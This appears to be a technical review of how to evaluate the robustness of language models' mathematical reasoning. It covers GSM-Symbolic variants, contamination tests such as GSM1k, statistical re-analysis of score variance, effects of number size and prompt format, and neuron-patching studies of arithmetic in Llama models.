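In GSM-Symbolic, new numbers nearly always bring a new answer. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of changing the numbers from the effect of changing the answer. For example, if Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, he has 25. The model's answer should stay the same when the numbers change to 10 and 15, which also add up to 25, but it should change when they become 10 and 20, which add up to 30.

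They treated these changes as interventions on the input. The direct effect of the numbers is how often the model changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, and the total effect is how often it does so when the correct answer changes. With $g$ and $g'$ for the correct answers before and after, and $r$ and $r'$ for the model's answers,

$$\text{direct} = \Pr(r' \neq r \mid g' = g), \qquad \text{total} = \Pr(r' \neq r \mid g' \neq g)$$

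A perfect model would have a direct effect of 0 and score 1 on the other measure. Both measures are needed, because a model that answered 7 to every question would also have a direct effect of 0. The same method can test the effect of wording by replacing the story with another that requires the same operations.

The researchers used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three, and read the answer from the model's next-token probabilities. When they replaced the numbers without changing the correct answer, OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003 changed its answer in 17 per cent of cases with two numbers and 87 per cent with three. The researchers describe this as unstable behaviour, but low accuracy could produce the same figures. If a model solves each version independently with probability $a$ and never gives the same wrong answer twice, its two answers differ with probability $1-a^2$, which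 is 17 per cent for $a$ = 0.91 and 87 per cent for $a$ = 0.36. The increase may show only that Davinci-003 could rarely calculate with three numbers in a single step.

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues also measured relative changes in probability, using the formula for $E$ that later patching studies adopted. By this measure, the total effect in GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, was about 1,000 times the direct effect. Yet the model changed its answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed. The formula is sensitive to small baseline probabilities, which may partly explain the mismatch and makes the share of changed answers easier to interpret.

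Numbers had a larger direct effect than wording in the models without instruction tuning, but wording mattered at least as much as numbers in the Davinci models. The Davinci result differs from the pattern in GSM-Symbolic, which did not compare wording with numbers while keeping the answer fixed.

Negi and colleagues keep every value in a problem the same, as well as the answer. Their software picks a whole number in a GSM8K question, replaces it with a more complicated expression and confirms that the expression has the same value. There are three kinds of expression, so an 8 may become 7 + 42/42, log(exponential(8)) or 7 + (cos²(28) + sin²(28)).

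| Solver | Original questions | Arithmetic | Logarithm and exponential | Trigonometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8% | 79.0% | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8% | 94.1% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
| People | 84.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 46.0% |

The models in this table received a plain prompt without examples, while people were shown how to solve an example and answered a random sample of 50 questions. The people's accuracy fell by an average of 28 points, although they can hardly have memorised GSM8K. A fall on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model had memorised the originals. The identities also test whether the solver recognises and simplifies an unfamiliar expression. Worked examples help with this. When Gemma 2 9B saw five that contained such identities, its score on logarithms and exponentials rose from 35.6 to 72.8 per cent.

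A substituted expression may also equal the original number under only one reading of its notation. One question is about Allen's age in "exponential(log(10)) years", which is 10 if "log" means the natural logarithm. An eight-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek used the base-10 logarithm, which gives $e^1$, or about 2.7 years, and answered 101.7 instead of 109. The software had confirmed the value only under the intended reading, so "ln" would have been better.

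### New questions instead of new versions

A template can only produce variants of a question the model may have seen. If a model has memorised the steps for solving each GSM8K question, it will do well on variants with different numbers even if it can't solve other problems of the same difficulty. To detect this, researchers need problems written from scratch.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8K, called GSM1k. New problems can't match old ones exactly, so they had to show that the two sets were equally hard. They matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8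 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions.

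The same paper describes a related test by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who rewrote problems from the high-school benchmark MATH as small programs. Each run produces a question with new numbers, which is used only once. Their results suggested substantial leakage, even for leading models. This functional version of MATH protects against memorised answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, because only the numbers change.

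Using both designs is more informative than using either alone. A model that has memorised specific answers should do worse on both new instances and new problems, while one that has memorised recipes should do worse only on new problems. A lower score on either doesn't mean that the model relied only on memory. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, yet it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, none of which could have been in its training data.

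## Separating real variance from sampling noise and harder numbers

In GSM-Symbolic, models' scores varied between the 50 sets of new questions and were usually lower than on the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took both results as signs that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But a model with a sound method would also score differently from set to set if it sometimes miscalculated, and any 100 questions may happen to be easy. Interpreting the scores therefore requires an estimate of how much they would vary by chance.

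### How much variation chance produces

Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.99 points across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not compare this spread with chance, but their published figures are enough to do so. If the model had the same probability $p$ of solving every question, its score on $n$ questions would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.791\times 0.209}{100}} = 0.0407$$

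or 4.07 points. The actual spread is smaller than that.

The gap of over 12 points between the model's best and worst sets is about what we would expect from 50 draws from a normal distribution. The highest and lowest of 50 draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13 points here. For Phi-3.5-mini, with a standard deviation of 3.38, the same rule gives 15 points, which also matches the reported gap. These gaps therefore add no evidence beyond the standard deviations.

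Mirzadeh and colleagues found it interesting that scores varied at all when only names and values changed. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reply that such variation would be surprising only if models never made arithmetic mistakes. They published their re-analysis as a blog post and later revised it for ICLR Blogposts as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*.

### What the spread does show

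Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the scores vary less than a constant probability would predict, and they suggest that differences between templates are the reason. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of these differences.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model solves an instance of template $i$. Most of the models always chose the most probable next token, so their answer to a given question was fixed, and $p_i$ is the share of the template's possible instances that the model solves. Each set contains one instance of each of the $m$ templates. If results on different templates are independent, the variance of a set's score is

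$$s^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{w}{m}$$

where $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. For Gemma2-9b-it, $w$ = 100 × 0.0299² = 0.089. The total variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.791 × 0.209 = 0.165, and it has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = w + \mathrm{Var}(p_i), \qquad 0.165 = 0.089 + 0.076$$

About 54 per cent of the variance therefore lies between instances of the same template, and the rest lies between templates. This estimate is imprecise because there are only 50 sets, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 38 to 84 per cent. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the software drew the values for each template separately, but it would fail if some sets had larger numbers throughout.

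So the model's success depends considerably on the particular names and values. If it had memorised a recipe for some templates and carried it out perfectly, $w$ would be zero. A separate run of the benchmark by Długosz and colleagues allows a direct check. Gemma2-9b-it got every question right or every question wrong on 42 of the 100 templates, so on the other 58 the result depended on the instance. Across their 20 models, the number of all-right or all-wrong templates ranged from 10 to 56.

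The same formula reveals a problem with the longer questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that scores vary more as they add clauses, and they suggest that pattern-matching becomes harder. Ivanova and colleagues call the increase a trivial consequence of falling accuracy, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini's results show that this explains the direction of the change but not its size:

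| | One clause fewer | Standard | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| Reported standard deviation | 1.98 | 3.38 | 5.43 | 6.32 |
| Standard deviation with constant $p$ | 3.30 | 3.83 | 4.78 | 4.97 |

Because $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ cannot be negative, differences between templates can only reduce the spread below the value in the last row. Yet the two largest reported values are above it, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 6.32 and 4.97. Gemma2-9b-it also exceeds the limit with two added clauses (6.00 against 4.93). Either the results within a set were not independent, or these sets contained fewer questions than the 100 the paper describes. Until someone finds out which, the larger spread on long questions is not good evidence for either side.

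### Which test to use for the fall in accuracy

Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0 per cent on the original questions, 7.9 points above its average on the new ones. Whether this gap is larger than chance would explain depends on how a statistical test treats the original score.

| Treatment of the original score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with no error of its own | $7.9 / (2.99/\sqrt{50})$ | $t \approx 19$ |
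| One more draw from the same templates | $7.9 / (2.99\sqrt{1+1/50})$ | $z \approx 2.6$ |
| 100 questions unrelated to the 5,000 new ones | $7.9 / 4.10$ | $z \approx 1.9$ |

At the usual 5 per cent level, a result is significant if $z$ is above 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues used the first test and found significant differences for most of the models they plotted, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as exceptions. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and is at least as uncertain as the score on any one new set. Adding new sets would increase $t$ without limit, even though they would provide no more information about the original questions.

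The second test is the most suitable if the original values are typical of those the template can produce. It gives 1.7 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.05 for GPT-4o. Even the 2.6 for Gemma2-9b-it is modest evidence, because it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, and a simple correction for testing 25 models would require one below 0.002.

The third test does not account for the templates that both groups of questions share, so it counts differences between templates as noise and misses some real effects. Ivanova and colleagues used such a test, Fisher's exact test, because the results for individual questions were not public. They found that three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the new questions and one (Llama3-8b) did significantly better.

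They then looked for a trend across models. Related models tend to have similar results, so they used only the largest model from each of seven families. A signed-rank test, which compares the sizes and directions of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.047 for these models and 0.078 for the smallest model from each family.

Even this weak evidence may be overstated, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, nearly all the models would score higher on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that 21 of the 25 models had scores on the original questions more than one standard deviation away from their average on the new sets, mostly above it. The shared questions also weaken this evidence, because the 21 results are not independent.

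In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test but accept that the results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They also doubt that extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper's main focus. But they treat the fall as a possible sign of leaked questions, and that argument works only if chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

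The size of the effect on GSM-NoOp, the set with irrelevant clauses, is not in dispute, although there are doubts about what its questions mean. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible with seven models.

### Running the models again

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the original 25 models on the same questions. They left out the four OpenAI models and one Phi-3 model that they could not get to work. Their results help explain the five pairs of models with identical scores in the original table:

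| Pair | Published average for both | Base model, new run | Tuned model, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2b | 8.2% | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 7b | 25.6% | 47.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemma2 2b | 40.1% | 20.9% | 41.8% |
| Gemma2 9b | 79.1% | 61.1% | 82.6% |
| Llama3 8b | 74.6% | 47.4% | 69.9% |

In every pair, the published figure is closer to the tuned model's new result, so the duplicated scores probably belong to the tuned models. This affects two of Ivanova and colleagues' four significant results. In the new run, the base version of Gemma-7b barely changed (48.0 to 47.7 per cent), and the base version of Llama3-8b did worse on the new questions.

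Długosz and colleagues report differences of up to 27 points between their scores and the published ones, and suspect the models had been updated. But the largest differences all come from the base models in this table. For the other 15 models, scores on the new questions differed by at most 8 points. The variant effect still differed by nearly 9 points for one model, although both teams tried to use the same prompt.

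To test the variant effect, they used a mixed model, a regression that allows each template its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_i$$

Here $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new instance, and $u_i$ is the random intercept of template $i$. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_1}$ is below 1 if the model does worse on new instances. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, fitted the regression to them and repeated this 2,000 times. Drawing whole templates keeps each original question together with its 50 instances.

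Eight models showed a significant variant effect before a Holm–Bonferroni correction for the number of models tested, and only one, Phi-2, did afterwards. Its score fell from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, with an odds ratio of 0.23. The next lowest corrected p-value was 0.25.

This doesn't mean that the other 19 models had no variant effect. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average if the one increase is included. For a model like Gemma2-9b-it, the comparison would miss a true fall of 5 points more than half the time, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points:

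$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w}{m}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

With $w$ = 0.089, $m$ = 100 templates and $k$ = 50 instances each, this is 3.0 points. Cutting the instances from 50 to five raises it only to 3.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from having a single original question for each template. Using 400 templates with five instances each would lower it to 1.6 and require fewer than half as many new questions. (The formula assumes that the variant effect is the same for every template. If it varies, having more templates matters even more.)

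The new run covers only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether larger, proprietary or more recent models have a variant effect.

### Larger numbers in the new questions

Even a reliable fall in accuracy could occur because calculations with larger numbers are harder. Ivanova and colleagues examined the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print in full. In the original question, a child has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, so the answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original question.

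In one instance from the new run, the numbers are 71, 47 and 30, and the total is 238. The three numbers sum to 148, so the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 got 158 for the sum, subtracted in the wrong order and concluded that the problem contained an error.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much the larger numbers matter by testing two models on plain sums and predicting how often each would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, they predicted 82.1 per cent with the template's ranges and 86.6 per cent with ranges closer to the original values. The 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template is too few to explain the average over 100, but it shows that larger numbers can lower accuracy even if a model always chooses the right steps.

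Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection. They acknowledge that the new questions have more three-digit answers, but they argue that the range of numbers does not grow significantly and that modern models can handle it. Their evidence is that Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. The same may not be true of smaller models such as Phi-3.5-mini.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two groups of questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.12 (p < 0.001). In other words, there is some size below which 12 percentage points fewer of the numbers lie in the new questions than in the originals. To measure the effect on accuracy, they gave each question a score for its numbers $n$:

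$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

For the question about toys, $\gamma$ rises from 5.1 with the original numbers to 7.4 with the new ones. When $\gamma$ was added to the mixed model for each of the eight language models with a significant variant effect, larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy in four of them. For Phi-3.5-mini, each additional unit of $\gamma$ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the increase of 2.3 in the toy question would roughly halve those odds.

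Including $\gamma$ made the variant effect non-significant in four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues attribute these cases to number size, but the estimates only partly support this. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for new instances moved from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half the effect on the logarithmic scale. For Gemma-2b, it moved from 0.42 to 0.49, which removes less than a fifth. An estimate can lose significance while hardly changing, so number size may explain a good part of the effect in some models and little of it in others.

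The measure is also crude because it leaves out fractions, decimals, carries and the size of intermediate results. A better design would generate new instances whose calculations match the original in digits and carries.

### Different prompts, different explanations

Długosz and colleagues then looked for other causes by testing the same eight models with four alternative prompts. All four kept the eight worked examples but presented the solutions differently. One reworded the solutions, and another also divided them into what is given, what to find and how to find it. The last two asked for a short Python program, one with this division and one without, so that the computer did the arithmetic.

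The table gives the change in accuracy from the original to the new questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
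| Gemma2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

The researchers attribute Phi-2's fall to weak arithmetic, because it disappears when Python does the calculations. They suspect that Gemma-2b has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, since the structured prompt removes the gap. They find no better explanation than patterns learned in training for Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, whose variant effect was significant only with the original prompt and doesn't seem to depend on number size. Llama3-8B often gave empty answers when asked to follow the new formats, which they compare to people failing at two tasks at once.

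The case is strongest for Phi-2. With simple code, its accuracy rose from 39.7 to 66.6 per cent on the new questions, but only from 60.0 to 63.0 on the original ones. So Phi-2 can set up the steps for many new instances that it otherwise gets wrong. This does not rule out memory, because Phi-2 may have memorised the calculations in the original questions, which would explain why code helped so little there. Number size explains only about a fifth of its variant effect. Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt but not with the others, which may have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

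This explanation is much weaker for Gemma-2b. The structured prompt raised its accuracy on the new questions by only 2.5 points, to 14.5 per cent, and lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 19 to 12 per cent. The gap disappeared mostly because the model did worse on the original questions, so its disappearance is little evidence that the structure helped.

Selection complicates all of these explanations. The researchers chose the eight models for their large falls with the original prompt, and some of those falls were probably large by chance. On average, such falls will shrink in any second test, even if the new prompt makes no difference. Running the other 12 models with the same prompts would show how much of the change comes from selection. The researchers present the explanations as hypotheses to be tested by activation patching or circuit tracing.

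### Steady heuristics and noisy algorithms

A large spread in scores doesn't show that a model lacks an algorithm. A hypothetical model might follow a general procedure that always finds the right steps, but get each calculation right only 92.5 per cent of the time. On problems with three calculations each, it would solve 79 per cent of the questions, and its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, more than Gemma2-9b-it's.

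A second model has memorised recipes for 79 of the 100 templates. It solves every instance of those templates and fails on the other 21, so it scores exactly 79 per cent on every set and its standard deviation is zero. A large bag of heuristics could also score consistently if its rules overlapped enough to solve 99 per cent of the instances of every template. Its scores would then have a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

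The spread therefore measures how much success depends on the particular instance, but not why. To learn more, researchers need a model of the errors that an algorithm with unreliable steps would make. If calculation $j$ involves $d_j$ digits and $c_j$ carries and fails with probability $\varepsilon(d_j, c_j)$, the chance of solving a correctly set-up problem is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_j \big(1-\varepsilon(d_j,c_j)\big)$$

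Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ from plain sums and use it to predict which instances the model will miss. Failures on instances with easy calculations would then point to trouble with the set-up. Ivanova and colleagues took a first step towards this with their toy question, but they could not check their predictions because they had no results for individual instances.

Even a good fit would not show how a language model calculates. In Ivanova and colleagues' data, each carry lowered the odds that Llama3-8B-instruct would get a sum right by about 19 per cent, while carries had no clear effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The Llama result, like close carry errors, is consistent with both a noisy algorithm and imprecise heuristics.

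### Variation between repeated runs

Many models choose their tokens partly at random, so they may solve a question in one run and fail it in the next. In the ICML workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) studied this additional source of variation on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for AI agents. They started from a Rasch model, in which the log odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty.

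If the runs on a task were independent and had exactly the predicted probability $p$, the number of successes in $n$ runs would follow a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek found more variation than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. They allowed for it with a Beta-Binomial distribution, in which the probability itself varies around $p$. In its usual form, the variance of the number of successes is

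$$np(1-p)\left[1+\frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ means more overdispersion. With ten runs, $p$ = 0.5 and $\kappa$ = 9, the variance is 1.9 times the binomial value. Ten such runs therefore contain only about as much information as five independent ones.

The extension fitted both benchmarks much better. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but it showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty of the agents' scores. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, also reports that repeated runs are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

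Overdispersion can arise when a model is consistently better or worse on a particular task than its general ability would predict. A leaked question could cause this, but so could a model's strength in geometry. In tests on equivalent problems, ten runs of one question therefore can't replace ten different instances. Researchers should treat runs as grouped within instances, and instances as grouped within templates.

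### Checks before interpreting a fall

A lower score on new instances can have at least four causes besides the lack of a general method, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Test the model on newly written problems of equal difficulty. Compare the original questions only with instances whose numbers are equally hard. |
| Larger numbers | Make sure each template can generate its original question. Match digits and carries, and repeat the test with a calculator or code. |
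| Prompt format | Use several prompts chosen in advance, and report accuracy on both groups of questions, not just the difference. |
| Answer extraction | Read a sample of wrong answers from both groups. Count empty answers and answers in the wrong format separately. |

The last check takes the least effort and can make the others unnecessary. Długosz and colleagues' software looked for a number after "The final answer is" and otherwise took the last number in the response. When Phi-2 was asked for the price of hiring a car for a few hours, it kept doubling the hourly rate for more than 40 hours until its output broke off in the middle of a number. The software would then have taken a meaningless figure as its answer. Such a response is certainly wrong, but it is weak evidence of how well the model multiplies.

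These checks are much easier if researchers publish the result for every instance, along with the exact model version and prompt. Averages and standard deviations were enough to estimate the variance within templates, but not to tell which instances the models failed or whether different models failed the same ones.

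## Tracing a failure on one wording to the model's neurons

Tests on equivalent problems show that a change of wording can make a model fail, but not where in the network the failure begins. To locate it, researchers can compare a successful run with a failed one on the same calculation. Naganna and colleagues did this with three Llama models, posing the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. The models had to give each answer as a single token, so they computed it in one forward pass.

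The paper reports exact accuracy only for multiplication, where the gaps between formats are large. The models answered 2,520 multiplications in each format:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

Llama3-8B got 621 of these problems wrong in symbols but only 78 in code. It must have solved at least 543 of the 621 in code, so it can calculate these products. The word problems are probably difficult for a different reason. Llama3.2-3B multiplies much better than Llama3.2-1B in code but hardly better in words, which suggests that the difficulty lies in how the models read the problem.

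### The neurons that all three formats use

The study has five steps:

1. For each format and operation, take 100 prompts that the model answers correctly and rank the neurons from layer 16 onward by their patching effect at the last token.
2. Keep the neurons that are among the top $k$ of their layer in all three formats.
3. Replace every other neuron in those layers with its average, to see whether the shared neurons are sufficient.
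4. Replace only the shared neurons with their averages, to see whether they are necessary.
5. Find calculations that the model solves in one format (the donor) and fails in another (the target). Copy the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the donor run into the target run, and count how many answers become correct.

Relative to the length of the lists, the overlap between formats was greatest when $k$ was between 50 and 100. For addition in Llama3-8B, the final shared set has 784 neurons. If the lists had 200 neurons per layer, as the method section implies, that is about a quarter of each list. Three random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average, so chance can't explain the overlap.

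It is harder to say whether a quarter is a lot, because two samples of prompts in the same format would also produce somewhat different lists, and Naganna and colleagues do not report how different. In one experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from repeated samples of the same task overlapped by 0.79 (1 means identical), while circuits for two different computations overlapped by 0.21. The paper's main finding is that circuits with different components can still work almost equally well when exchanged. Partial overlap is therefore compatible with both shared and separate mechanisms, and the interventions are needed to distinguish them.

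Keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction. Faithfulness improved more gradually for multiplication and division. Removing shared neurons lowered faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left the attention heads and all earlier layers intact, so the results concern only the last stage of the calculation.

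Random neurons are also a weak control. Every prompt in the study ends with a number, so the shared neurons might help the model write any number, whether or not it had to calculate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a stricter control, which compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. Here, the most useful comparison task would be copying a number from the prompt.

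Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* provides some outside support for a shared arithmetic stage. It describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons respond in very similar ways across four tasks, including calculations with days and months.

### Repairing a failed answer

Copying the shared neurons' activations repaired most failures in Llama3-8B, while copying those of random neurons repaired almost none. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97 per cent of the wrong answers to problems written in symbols, whether the activations came from code or word problems. For multiplication the figure was 80 to 85 per cent. For division it was about 90 per cent with activations from word problems but varied more with code, and fell as the researchers copied more neurons.

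Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activation states of a shared circuit, not from distinct circuits. The repairs don't establish this, because the donor run had the same operands and therefore the same answer. Suppose the model solves 7 × 13 in code but fails on it in symbols. Late in the code run, the neurons' activations already push the output towards 91. Copying them into the failed run could make it output 91 even if the model had misread an operand or never identified the operation in that run.

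The study's measurements make this likely. From layer 19 onward, which includes 13 of the 16 patched layers, linear probes could read the answer from the last token more than half the time. Most labels of the shared addition neurons also concern the result, not the operands. Copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer would repair every failure by construction, since the model would output the donor's answer. The study found that a small set of neurons is enough to carry that answer from one format to another. This is good evidence that the formats share a way of writing the answer, but it doesn't explain why one of them failed.

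The study includes a control that bears on this problem. In the "mismatched" condition, the activations come from a donor run with different operands. Naganna and colleagues describe it in their method, but neither their text nor their captions give its result. Even a clear result might not help much, because they measure only how often the target's answer becomes correct and how high its logit is. Suppose the target is 7 × 13 and the donor is 8 × 12. There are three possible outcomes:

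| What the donor's neurons carry | Answer after the swap | Counted as a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's answer | 96 | No |
| A general signal that helps the model calculate | 91 | Yes |
| Information too specific to fit the target | Some other number | No |

A high repair rate would support Naganna and colleagues' conclusion. A low rate would be evidence against a general signal, but it would not show that the swap had copied in an answer. To show that, researchers would have to count how often the model gives the donor's answer, 96. They could also use donors with different operands but the same product. If 6 × 16 in code repaired 8 × 12 in symbols, the neurons would be carrying the result rather than the operands.

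Another useful control would copy neurons that matter just as much in code but are not on the shared list. If these repaired as many failures, the repair would not depend on the neurons being shared. The main results also cover only transfers into symbols. Llama3-8B failed 875 multiplications posed as word problems but solved at least 797 of them in code, which leaves plenty of cases for testing transfers from code into word problems.

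### Do the neurons keep the same role?

Naganna and colleagues also classified the shared neurons separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' method. They grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand remainder". The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. The overlap is the number of families assigned to a neuron in every format compared, divided by the number assigned to it in at least one.

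| Operation | Neurons with identical families in all formats | Overlap across three formats | Overlap between two formats | Two-format overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The average overlap across three formats is 0.64, although only 30.6 per cent of the neurons keep exactly the same families. Both figures can be true because most neurons have several families. For example, a neuron that has three families in symbols and code but loses one of them in words has an overlap of 0.67 without being an exact match.

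The last two columns come from a separate significance test. Its overlaps are lower than the paper's main results (0.83 for addition and 0.67 for division), probably because the two calculations treat unlabelled neurons differently. The comparison with chance is still useful. Multiplication has the highest two-format overlap in the table, but most of that overlap would be expected by chance, because broad rules such as "the result is even" fit so many neurons.

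Some of the remaining agreement follows from the method. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 when the problem is written in symbols, and from 600 to 700 when it is written in code, would count as keeping its role because both rules belong to the same family. For rules about the result, the labels also depend on the neuron's output vector, which is the same in every format. The significance test shuffles labels between neurons, so it can't correct for this. Here too, classifying unimportant neurons would give the base rate of agreement.

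In Llama3.2-1B, the smallest model, the addition neurons have more labels for the result than for a single operand in code (495 to 230), but fewer in word problems (333 to 400). The same neurons therefore seem to play partly different roles in the two formats.

### Identifying the operation before calculating

A word problem, unlike a written sum, requires the model to work out which operation to use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, measured this step separately from the calculation. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers asked models for the answer, for the expression 12 × (50/60) without its value, for the same expression with letters instead of numbers, or for the value of the finished expression.

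Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K without letting them write out steps. The models were much better at forming expressions than at calculating them. When four of the models could write out their steps, accuracy on calculating expressions rose by 58.7 points on average, but accuracy on forming expressions with letters rose by only 6.7. The researchers argue that low scores, including drops on changed versions of a problem, may come mainly from arithmetic errors rather than poor reasoning.

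However, the comparison favours forming expressions, because a model writes an expression such as 12 × (50/60) over many tokens, and so many forward passes, but has to produce the value of a multi-step expression almost at once. On SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, small Llama models by contrast often calculated finished expressions better than they formed them. Naganna and colleagues' word problems also need only one step, so models could well be worse at identifying the operation there than at carrying it out.

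Cheng and colleagues then looked for the two stages inside Llama3-8B. They patched the last token with activations from another problem, one layer at a time. When the donor was a story about 5 + 3 and the target a story about 11 − 7, the effect depended on the layer:

| Layer patched | Information at the last token | Answer that gains probability |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | The operation | 18, from 11 + 7 |
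| 15–16 | The operation and the arriving operands | 8, the donor's answer |
| 18 | The start of the calculation | 8, now almost certain |

The last row shows the problem with Naganna and colleagues' repairs. By layer 18, a patch at the last token can transfer the donor's answer whatever the target's operands are. Cheng and colleagues replaced the whole vector at one layer, while Naganna and colleagues replaced selected neurons in all the late layers, but both interventions act after the model has identified the operation.

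In their most useful experiment, Cheng and colleagues took activations from a story about $x - y$, which contained no numbers, and patched them into a story about 5 + 3. From layer 13 onward, the answer 2 gained probability relative to 8 and eventually overtook it. This also worked when the two stories had quite different wording. Because the first story had no numerical answer to copy, the model must have applied its subtraction to the numbers in the second.

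This is strong evidence that the operation is an intermediate value in the model's procedure for word problems. It doesn't show that the model subtracts with an algorithm, because a bag of heuristics could produce the answer once the model has the operation and operands. Cheng and colleagues also used the patch to change answers, not to repair failures, so it is still unknown how many failures on word problems start with the wrong operation.

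### Different routes for the operands

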